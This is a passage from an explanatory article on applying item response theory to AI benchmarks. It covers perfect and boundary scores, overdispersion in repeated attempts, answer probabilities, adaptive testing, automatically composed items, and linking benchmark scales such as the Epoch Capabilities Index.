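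Choi applied the model to a well-known data set in which 1,000 people answered five questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Of these, 298 answered all five correctly. The posterior mean puts them at 67% of mastery, the posterior mode at 75% and maximum likelihood at 100%. The posterior standard deviation is 18 percentage points.

A bounded scale can make a boundary score harder to notice, because "100% of mastery" looks like a finding, whereas an estimate of infinity is an obvious warning. In one of Choi's simulations, maximum likelihood put everyone with a perfect score at 1, although their true levels were between 0.81 and 0.99. The usual standard error also shrinks to zero for these people, whose levels are the least certain, because the Fisher information in this model grows without limit as ability approaches 1.

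In three simulations, Choi found that the bounded model measured ability no more accurately than the standard one. In one, he raised the ability of the group until 24.7% of its members had perfect scores. Among the top fifth, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability was 0.276 for the standard model and 0.281 for the bounded one. People with perfect scores have identical answers, so no model can use those answers to tell them apart. The bounded model also tracked growth over time about as well as the standard one. Its estimates were about as sensitive to changes in the calibration group, so a figure such as "62% of mastery" depends on who else took the test. When the group's average ability rose by three standard deviations and Choi recalibrated the items, the bounded model's estimates for the same 200 people moved by 69% of the spread in scores, compared with 71% for the standard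 model.

In another comparison, especially relevant to leaderboards, Choi scored a very able group on a full set of 25 items and measured how well each method recovered people's expected success rate on those items. The typical error was 0.094 for the standard model, 0.068 for the bounded model and 0.054 for the plain percentage of right answers. Both models pulled the scores towards the average of an earlier, weaker group. When every AI model takes the same easy test and we want to know how well they do on that test, the raw score may be the best estimate. But when people answered only the 12 easy items, the plain percentage had an error of 0.238 in estimating success on the full set, compared with about 0.10 for both models.

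Choi advises reporting the posterior mode with the posterior standard deviation, and flagging boundary scores instead of presenting them as ability levels. This advice applies equally well to unbounded scales.

### Repeated attempts

Human test takers usually answer each question once, because they would remember it the second time. An AI model can start afresh on each attempt, so evaluators can record the number of successes in n attempts instead of a single 0 or 1. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) argues that benchmark scores based on one randomly sampled answer per question have high variance, and models the number of correct answers across several attempts.

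*CWE-bench* (2026) gives a simple example from software security. Each agent attempted each of 250 tasks four times, and the researchers fitted a Rasch model that treats an agent's successes on a task as a binomial count, which assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Because every agent attempted every task equally often, the ability estimates rank the agents in the same order as their average success rates. The model is mainly useful for placing agents and tasks on one scale. The researchers estimate that the strongest agent would fail more than half the time on 66 tasks, with an uncertainty interval from 48 to 78.

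If attempts are independent, n attempts at a task provide n times as much information as one. This can raise the lower limit on the ability of a model that is always right. Suppose a model attempts 25 Rasch tasks of difficulty 0 once each and solves them all. A model with an ability below 2.06 would do this less than 5% of the time. If it solves each task four times out of four, the limit rises to 3.49. There is still no upper limit, and more correct attempts at the same tasks would never produce one. If the model gives the same answer every time, for example because the evaluator has turned off random sampling, the extra attempts add no information.

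*OpenGameEval* made 16 attempts for each pair of model and task, and the model succeeded every time or never in 54.7% of the pairs. To keep the estimates finite, the researchers replaced 16 successes with 15.5 and zero with 0.5. They describe this as a deliberate bias towards the middle and warn against interpreting the size of the difficulty estimates.

Making this correction separately for each pair of model and task has a much larger effect than adding half a failure to the total. All 13 models solved one of the tasks in all 208 attempts, which the correction treats as 6.5 failures. If all the models had an ability of 0 and the task had a discrimination of 1, its estimated difficulty would be −3.43. Adding half a success and half a failure to the total would give −6.03. This task's difficulty is of little interest because an agent that does nothing also passes it, but the correction would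 affect a model's estimated ability in the same way. A model that passed every attempt at 84 tasks would be counted as failing 42 times. If the tasks all had a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the model's estimated ability would be 3.43 with a standard error of only 0.16, which looks precise even though a perfect score sets no upper limit on ability.

### Runs that vary more than binomial sampling predicts

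The binomial model assumes that ability and difficulty fully determine an AI model's chance of success on a task. In practice, an AI model may do much better on one task than on another of the same difficulty. Repeated attempts at a task then tend to succeed or fail together, and the success counts vary more than the binomial model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion.

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026), add one parameter to the Rasch model to allow for it. The model uses ability and difficulty to calculate an average chance of success p, then draws the actual chance for each pair of model and task from a beta distribution around p. The parameter κ (kappa) controls how tightly the actual chances cluster around p. The resulting count follows a beta-binomial distribution, with variance

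np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)).

The first part, np(1 − p), is the binomial variance. As κ grows, the second part approaches 1 and the binomial model returns.

The beta-binomial version fitted much better on both AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. Standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty, but the rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.995, so checking only whether the ranking is stable would not reveal the problem.

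*HoF-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern when ten AI models each made four attempts to rediscover known software vulnerabilities. The researchers compared statistical models by how well they should predict new data, measured in log-likelihood units. The beta-binomial Rasch model, which adds one parameter for overdispersion, beat the binomial one by 155 units, with a standard error of 21. With so few test takers, adding a separate discrimination parameter for each vulnerability did not help.

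The correlation between two attempts at the same task is 1/(κ + 1), so attempts agree more when κ is small. *HoF-Bench* describes a smaller κ as meaning that repeated attempts agree less than independent coin tosses would, which is the opposite of what the formula implies. With κ = 3, the correlation is 0.25, four attempts are worth about 2.3 independent ones, and 16 are worth about 3.4. No number of attempts is worth more than κ + 1 independent ones, which is 4 here. Once each task has had a few attempts, money is therefore better spent on more tasks than on more attempts.

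This also weakens the evidence from a perfect record. For the model that solved 25 tasks four times each, the lower limit on ability falls from 3.49 with independent attempts to 3.14 with κ = 3.

Ignoring overdispersion can cause much larger errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studied language models that repeatedly judged the same answers. On one data set, the binomial model gave intervals about twelve times narrower than the beta-binomial model. The binomial model also underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 settings, typically by 0.31. The beta-binomial model did better but still underestimated the error rate in 26 of the 42. The study repeated judgments rather than benchmark attempts, but dependence between repetitions is the same kind of problem in both.

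### Answer probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, some AI models reveal the probability they assign to each option. The probability of the correct option, q, can replace the 0 or 1. In November 2026, Takayama and Shimizu proposed a fractional-response model that uses probabilities for the AI models that provide them and right-or-wrong answers for the rest. The scoring equation becomes

Σ a(q − P) = 0

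which is the same as before with q in place of x. It requires the average of q to follow the two-parameter curve but makes no assumption about how q is distributed around that average.

Probabilities can be far more informative than right-or-wrong answers because they vary less. If a model's chance of success on an item is 0.9, a single answer scores either 0 or 1 and has a variance of 0.09, while a reported probability will typically be much closer to 0.9. The variance of a fraction q between 0 and 1 can never exceed that of a right-or-wrong answer with the same average, because q² is at most q.

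Takayama and Shimizu compared probabilities with right-or-wrong answers for 22 AI models that had both kinds of records on MMLU. With the item parameters held fixed, the typical standard error of ability was 0.126 from probabilities, 0.502 from right-or-wrong answers and 0.175 from both. Using both was worse than using probabilities alone because the method gives the noisier right-or-wrong answers equal weight. Probabilities helped most in subjects where right-or-wrong answers gave very large standard errors. In medical genetics, the standard errors were 0.203 from probabilities and 1.904 from right-or-wrong answers. In professional law, which has over 1,500 questions, they were 0.031 and 0.084. Takayama and Shimizu had to leave out one right-or-wrong estimate because of separation.

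Probabilities could also help with the shortage of models for calibration. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding 100 more with right-or-wrong answers. The size of this advantage depends on the assumed noise. At an average of 0.5, the simulated probabilities had about a twentieth of the variance of a single answer, an assumption based partly on how much probabilities change when the same model answers again. A real model's probability can also be far from the fitted curve because the model has happened to learn a particular fact, and repeating the question would not reveal that variation.

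The probabilities that models assign to the right answers can separate models with perfect scores, but the resulting ability estimates depend on confidence, which can change without any change in knowledge. Suppose two models choose the right answer on all 100 items of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. If one always assigns it a probability of 0.90 and the other 0.99, their estimated abilities are 2.20 and 4.60. Halving the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, squares the odds of the more likely option on a two-option question. A probability of 0.90 becomes 0.988, and the estimated ability doubles from 2.20 to 4.39, although the model still prefers the same answers. If the reported probabilities are all exactly 1, the estimate is again infinite.

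The β³-IRT experiments show how much a classifier's confidence can affect its estimated ability. The researchers tested classifiers on images of the digits 3 and 5, with a fifth of the test labels deliberately flipped. AdaBoost had the third-highest accuracy of the nine classifiers listed, at 77.5%, but the lowest estimated ability, 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, it assigned the labelled class a probability of only 0.56. The ability estimate is fair as a measure of the quality of AdaBoost's probabilities, but misleading as a measure of how often it is right.

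Combining the two formats requires them to have the same average for a given model and item. These averages often differ when a model always gives its most likely answer. A model that assigns 0.6 to the right option on every item would have an estimated ability of 0.41 from its probabilities and infinity from its answers. In the MMLU data, right-or-wrong records tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did for the same models. Some developers do not release probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no simple probability for its final choice. The method is therefore least available for many of the models most likely to have perfect scores.

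### Reporting an extreme score

The usual standard error for a success rate p is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is zero for a perfect score. Error bars built from it rely on the central limit theorem, and Bowyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that such error bars are inadequate for small benchmarks. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* recommends using Bayesian intervals for the success rate and making more attempts until the interval is narrow enough.

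An interval that is narrow on the success-rate scale can be wide on the ability scale. For 100 right answers out of 100, a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely gives a 95% interval from 96.4% to 99.97%. This is less than four percentage points wide, but for items of difficulty 0 it corresponds to abilities from 3.3 to 8.3. A report about ability should therefore give the interval on the ability scale.

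It should also come with the prior that produced it and the result under at least one other reasonable prior. The table makes this comparison for the same perfect score. Its last row uses the square root of the information as a prior.

| Method | Estimated ability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | None | Above 3.49 |
| Normal prior, SD 1 | 3.36 | 2.6 to 4.5 |
| Normal prior, SD 3 | 5.16 | 3.6 to 9.0 |
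| Weighted likelihood | 5.30 | 3.7 to 12.2 |

The lower ends differ by about one unit and the upper ends by almost eight, because only the priors determine the upper ends. An evaluator who reported only the second row would seem to have shown that the model's ability is below 4.5, but the answers provide no evidence for that.

Readers also need to know when a score was at the boundary, because a finite estimate hides this. *CWE-bench* similarly uses hollow circles to mark tasks that every agent always or never solved. For repeated attempts, the report should give the number of both tasks and attempts, and indicate whether the interval allows for overdispersion.

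For this example, a short report could read: "The model answered all 100 items correctly, a boundary score. Its ability is probably above 3.5. The estimate is 3.4 with a normal prior of standard deviation 1 and 5.2 with a standard deviation of 3, and the test cannot set an upper limit." For a model that scores at chance, the report would give the assumed guessing rate and an upper limit on ability. Two models with perfect scores on the same items should appear as tied.

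## Changes in test design: matched items and linked scales

A test designer can add items that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and no prior or bias correction can make up for a lack of them. For a model with an ability of 7 on the Rasch scale, 50 items with a difficulty of 7 would give a standard error of 0.28. The model would pass items with a difficulty of 3 about 98% of the time, so reaching the same precision would take about 710 of them.

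When abilities range widely, items that suit one model are often too easy or too hard to measure another well. Evaluators can choose different items for each model from one calibrated bank, or they can give weak and strong models separate tests and link the results on one scale. Because the models then answer different items, comparisons between them depend on accurate estimates of item difficulty.

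### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test begins with a provisional ability estimate, usually 0. The testing program picks the unused item with the most Fisher information at that ability, records the model's answer and updates the estimate. It repeats these steps until the standard error falls below a set limit or the test reaches its maximum length.

Suppose a bank has Rasch items of every difficulty, and scoring uses a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2. The first item has a difficulty of 0. The model gets it right, so the ability estimate rises to 1.04, and the next item has that difficulty. Another right answer raises the estimate to 1.82. The model then fails an item of difficulty 1.82, and the estimate falls to 1.25. The steps become smaller as answers accumulate.

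Under the two-parameter model, the program also favours items with high discrimination, so it tends to pick items whose discrimination the calibration overestimated. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reduces reliance on a few items by choosing at random from the five most informative.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* applies adaptive testing to models during pretraining, when a model goes from almost random output to competent answers. The researchers calibrated two-parameter models for six benchmarks, including MMLU and the commonsense test HellaSwag, on 102 language models. They then tested six other models, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, at 61 to 94 points in each model's training.

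They used three measures of quality. The first is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks of the same skill. The second is how much measured performance fluctuates between training checkpoints, relative to its overall change. The third is the rank correlation between measured performance and the order of the checkpoints. The table compares adaptive tests with random selections of items.

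| Measure | Items per benchmark | Random items, accuracy | Random items, IRT | Adaptive items, IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation between checkpoints (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Correlation with training order (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
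| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Choosing items adaptively helped most on short tests. With 500 items, it hardly changed the rank distance but more than halved the variation between checkpoints. In a separate trial with a stopping rule, the number of HellaSwag items needed for one model ranged from about 20 early in training to more than 80 midway, so a fixed-length test would have used too many items early in training or too few midway.

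Adaptive tests also contained fewer mislabelled items, with an average of 0.01 in a 100-item MMLU test, compared with 0.75 when the items were chosen at random. The selection method favours items that discriminate well between models, which mislabelled items rarely do. But a sound multiple-choice item would also appear to discriminate poorly if all 102 calibration models had to guess the answer, so the method could exclude items that would be useful for testing stronger models.

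The evidence that the method delays saturation comes from models that were still far from perfect. In one example, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 random HellaSwag items levelled off during the last 30% of its training, while its ability estimate from 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. The bank still contained items that this model sometimes failed, so the example doesn't show how the method would handle a model that passes every item.

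### When the item bank is too easy

If an adaptive test has no hard items left, it can only give a strong model more items that are too easy. Suppose the 50 hardest items in a Rasch bank all have a difficulty of 3, and the test gives all 50 to each strong model.

| Ability of the model | Chance of success on each item | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Almost 0 |
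| 5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.2% |
| 7 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 40% |
| 9 | 0.998 | 2.85 | 88% |

The usual stopping rule can fail to detect this loss of precision. With a standard normal prior, a perfect score on the 50 items gives a posterior mode of 5.16. The standard error formula gives 0.46 at that ability. A program with a limit of 0.5 would stop and report a precise estimate of about 5, even though a model with an ability of 9 would usually get the same result. A safer rule would also require some failures on the hardest items before accepting the estimate.

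Items that no calibration model solved, like the 27 unresolved SWE-bench tasks, are of limited use because they all get the same difficulty estimate. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* therefore recommends updating the calibration regularly with new models.

### Composing items near the 50% point

Evaluators can also write new items when the existing ones are too easy for a model. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which automates this. The paper defines ability as a tendency to behave as intended and applies the method to four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with a user who is wrong.

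Each item combines a basic request with up to three additions that make it harder, such as a role-play frame, a length limit or a persuasive objection. A reference panel of nine open-weight models attempted each candidate item 40 times. The researchers kept an item if at least one panel model passed it on 20% to 80% of attempts, then calibrated the kept items with a Rasch model. This gave between 183 and 416 items per behaviour.

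A new model first takes an adaptive test from this bank. If its estimated ability is outside the panel's range, a search program composes items for it. For each item, the program estimates the model's pass rate p and calculates a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is highest when p is 0.5. It then favours the requests and additions that have produced high rewards. The panel also attempts the new items, and its known abilities place these items on the existing scale.

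The search worked fairly well on the nine panel models. Stronger models received harder items, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.97 across the four behaviours. But the Rasch model predicted individual pass rates poorly, with a typical error of 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model and behaviour. Sampling error alone would be about 8 points for 40 attempts at a 50% pass rate.

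Five models from other families provided a harder test. In seven of the 20 combinations of model and behaviour, the estimate from the full bank was outside the panel's range. The researchers composed new items for six of these, and the table gives the results for three of the six.

| Model and behaviour | Adaptive test | Full bank | Adaptive test plus new items | Full bank plus new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
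| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmful requests | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| phi-4, harmful requests | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, resisting pressure | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.35 | 2.96 |

Across all six cases, the average gap between the adaptive and full-bank estimates fell from 0.68 to 0.31 after the new items were added. Some of this improvement was automatic, because both estimates then included the same new answers. The remaining gap is much larger than the reported standard errors of 0.02 to 0.05, which don't account for calibration error or the poor fit of the Rasch model.

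The third row also shows that the adaptive estimate alone can be a poor guide to when to compose items. The panel's abilities for resisting pressure ranged from −2.44 to 2.18. The model's adaptive estimate of 1.78 was inside that range, so a rule based on it alone would not have started the search, although the estimate from the full bank was above it, at 3.13.

A more basic limit is that the panel models have to pass the new items sometimes. The best panel model had an ability of 1.05 on harmful requests. In 40 attempts at an item of difficulty 3.28, it would average about four passes, and the weakest panel model would average less than one. This is enough for a rough difficulty estimate. On an item 3.7 logits above its ability, even the best model would average only one pass in 40. For items harder than that, the results show little except that the item is very hard, and the panel needs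 stronger models.

More attempts per item could make up for a small panel to some extent. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which pass rates from as few as two models were enough for a reliable calibration. However, the simulated pass rates differed from the item curve by a standard deviation of only 0.01, which is the sampling error expected from 2,500 attempts at a 50% pass rate if the curve were exactly right. The errors of 14 to 34 points on the composed items suggest that real pass rates are much further from the curve, and extra attempts would not bring them closer.

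### Joining an easy test to a hard one

Linking puts results from two tests on one scale. It requires either models that took both tests or items that appear in both. Weak models can then take only the easy test and strong models only the hard one, as long as the link between the tests is good.

A simple method matches the mean and standard deviation of the shared models. If these models have mean m and standard deviation s on each test, the conversion is

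θ_easy = m_easy + (s_easy / s_hard)(θ_hard − m_hard).

For example, suppose three models took both tests, and their abilities are 1, 2 and 3 on the easy test's scale and −1.5, −1 and −0.5 on the hard test's scale. One unit on the hard scale equals two on the easy scale, so a strong model with an ability of 1 on the hard scale has an ability of 6 on the easy scale. If the true ratio were 1.8 instead of 2, the right value would be 5.6. The effect of an error in the ratio is small near the shared models but grows with distance from them, so it is largest for the strongest models.

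The shared models also need middling scores on both tests. Suppose an easy and a hard Rasch test each have 100 items, with all items in a test equally difficult. If a model gets 80 right on the easy test and 20 on the hard one, its scores give an estimate of the distance between the tests with a standard error of 0.35. For a model that gets 99 and 2 right, the standard error is 1.23. It would take about twelve models like the second to estimate the distance as precisely as with the first.

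*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* uses linking under very favourable conditions. The researchers split each benchmark into 6 to 50 sets of items, calibrated each set separately to save computing time, and linked the sets using thousands of models that had answered every item. An old benchmark and a new one usually have far fewer models in common.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a prominent example of linking. It combines 41 benchmarks of very different difficulty on one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

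1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter curve with a whole benchmark in place of an item and the percentage score in place of a right or wrong answer. Epoch fixes the origin and unit by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet an index of 130 and GPT-5 an index of 150.

The slope determines the range over which a benchmark is useful. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with similar capabilities, but over a narrower range than WeirdML.

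Epoch deals with extreme scores mostly by choosing which data to use. A model gets an index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This matters because the prior on capability is so wide and flat that it would barely constrain the estimate for a model with only extreme scores. Under this rule, a model far ahead of the existing benchmarks would have no index until someone tested it on harder ones. For weaker models, Epoch added older and easier benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a wider range of difficulties makes the estimates more precise. Many of those older scores come from the models' developers, who may have published only their best results.

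A calculation with Epoch's public code shows how much a well-matched benchmark helps. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, puts a model's index at 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. The uncertainty is the noise in the score divided by the slope of the curve of score against index, and that curve is 5.3 times flatter at 95% than at 50%.

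This example assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere, which exaggerates the contrast. In Epoch's current model, the noise is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the expected score, so it shrinks towards both ends of the scale. If the uncertainty at 50% stayed the same, the uncertainty at 95% would be about 1.7 points instead of 4. A benchmark with a difficulty of 176 and the same slope and noise would bring the uncertainty back to 0.75 points, provided its difficulty were known.

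That condition is hard to meet for a new benchmark. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version of the index, fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They think this version likely overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. Suppose the best current model scores 2% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is then 19 points above the model's index if its slope is 0.21, but 49 points above if its slope is 0.08. If a later model scored 50%, its index, estimated from this benchmark alone, would be 19 or 49 points higher than the current model's, depending on the slope. The later model's scores on other benchmarks would narrow this range only if they were not near the ceiling.

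### How errors build up along a chain

Ho and colleagues had scores for about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so comparing an old model with a recent one may depend on a series of links, each of which adds error. If every link has an independent standard error of 0.2 logits, the total standard error is 0.4 after four links and 0.6 after nine. Errors in the same direction build up faster. For example, if leaked test questions make the shared models look 0.1 logits too strong on the older test at each of nine links, the total bias is 0.9 logits.

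Testing companies have the same problem when they put each year's exam on the scale of the last. Guo, of the Educational Testing Service, notes that after many such steps the accumulated error is no longer negligible compared with the measurement error in the scores. One remedy is to link each new test to several earlier ones. *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, a study of data from 44 administrations of the SAT, the US college admission test, found that chains with only one link at each step drifted further than chains with several. Battauz (2011), in *IRT Methods for Chain and Multiple Equating*, derives standard errors for indirect links and a way to average several paths between the same two tests. Averaging two independent and equally precise paths reduces the standard error by about 30%. The reduction is smaller if the paths share a link, and averaging does not remove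 a bias that affects both.

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues report more encouraging results for AI benchmarks. They added benchmarks one at a time and calibrated each new one while keeping the parameters of a fixed set of earlier items unchanged. With 100 such items per benchmark, they predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points, and the error did not grow as they added more benchmarks.

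This does not show that the ability scale stayed fixed, because the researchers measured how well they predicted scores on the newest benchmark, and those predictions can remain accurate even if the scale drifts. They also added the benchmarks in random order, so the chain did not run from easy tests taken by weak models to hard tests taken by strong ones. The results are better evidence for keeping old items in use, since each new model answered items from every earlier benchmark and the link never depended on the latest benchmark alone.

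### How a link depends on the scale

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) tests whether new versions of benchmarks preserve the scale of the old ones. For six models with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa fitted a straight line that predicts the new score from the old one. A slope of 1 means the new test shifts all models' scores by the same amount, while any other slope means it stretches or compresses the gaps between them.

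The result depended on how Costa expressed the scores. The slope was 0.98 in logits, 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 with the logarithm of the scores. The first two figures are compatible because the models were closer to the ceiling on MMLU than on the new test. A rise from 80% to 90% is a gain of 0.81 logits, which on a harder test would take a model from 60% to 77%. The new test therefore appears to spread the models out when scores are in percentages, but only to be harder when they are in logits.

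The logit version fits the IRT models better, but six models are too few to confirm that the slope is 1 (the 95% interval is 0.79 to 1.16). For a model 3 logits above the average of the shared models on MMLU, uncertainty in the slope alone gives a range of 2.4 to 3.5 logits on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro also has more answer options and requires more reasoning, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability.

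Costa's second case was the time horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. For seven systems tested on both versions 1.0 and 1.1, the slope of the logarithm of the new time horizon against that of the old was 1.21 (interval 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling of the time horizon on version 1.0 therefore corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on version 1.1.

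With so few shared systems, the comparisons could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 shared systems for the MMLU pair and 31 for the METR pair, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Choosing systems with a wider spread of old scores could reduce these numbers, because the standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to that spread. Doubling the spread improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of systems, provided no system reaches the floor or ceiling of either test. Costa therefore recommends choosing shared systems from across the old score range and from different model families.

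### Which models to use for calibration

Adaptive tests and links both depend on the calibration pool. The evaluator can keep the weakest models in that pool, drop them, or calibrate different ranges of ability separately.

Random baselines are useful reference points, as the 2016 classifier experiment suggested, but they can distort the calibration of a model that doesn't account for guessing. Suppose a four-option item has a discrimination of 1, a difficulty of 0 and a lower asymptote of 0.25. The true chances of success are 29% at an ability of −3, 63% at 0 and 96% at 3. A two-parameter curve that matches the first two figures gives only 87% at 3, so fitting the weak models well makes the predictions for strong models worse. Because the behaviour of random baselines is already known, an evaluator can avoid this problem by calibrating without them and then scoring them with the item parameters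 fixed.

Weak but real models are harder to replace, because without them no model fails the easy items and there is little data on the lower asymptotes. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* drops only the models below the 0.1st percentile, whose answers made the three-parameter fit unstable. On WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark with about 5,200 models, this removes around five. Dropping them may help the fit converge. It was also meant to make the skewed distribution normal, but removing so few models can hardly do that.

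The researchers also dropped every item that more than 95% of the models passed. In a pool of that size, an item with a 96% pass rate still has about 200 failures, enough to estimate its difficulty reasonably well. These items are among the best matched to weak models, so dropping them makes the test less precise for those models. That matters for tracking progress from the earliest models onwards, though not for comparing the leading ones.

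The best pool therefore depends on which models the evaluator wants to compare. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* left out models trained further after pretraining, because its aim was to test models still in pretraining. A pool that suits today's models will also need updating. When *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* calibrated the science benchmark ARC on models released before May 2024, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126 for later models, compared with 0.084 when the models were split at random.

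Calibrating weak and strong models separately helps when items behave differently in the two groups, as Paquin and Jain found for early and newer models on MMLU. Each item can then have a separate curve for each group, and the items that have changed can be left out of the link. However, each calibration has a smaller sample, and linking adds error. Suppose 48 models are split into 20 weak, 20 strong and 8 in the middle that belong to both groups. Each item then has at most 28 answers per calibration, and the link depends on 8 models, far fewer than the 23 to 31 in Costa's estimates.

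With a pool that small, it is usually better to run one calibration and then refit without the weakest third of the models. If the gaps between the strong models change substantially relative to one another, the weak models are influencing the part of the scale that matters most. With several hundred models, separate calibrations become practical, but only if enough models lie between the two groups. Evaluators can ensure this by keeping a set of open-weight models of varied ability and running them on every new benchmark. Costa lists this among the design requirements.
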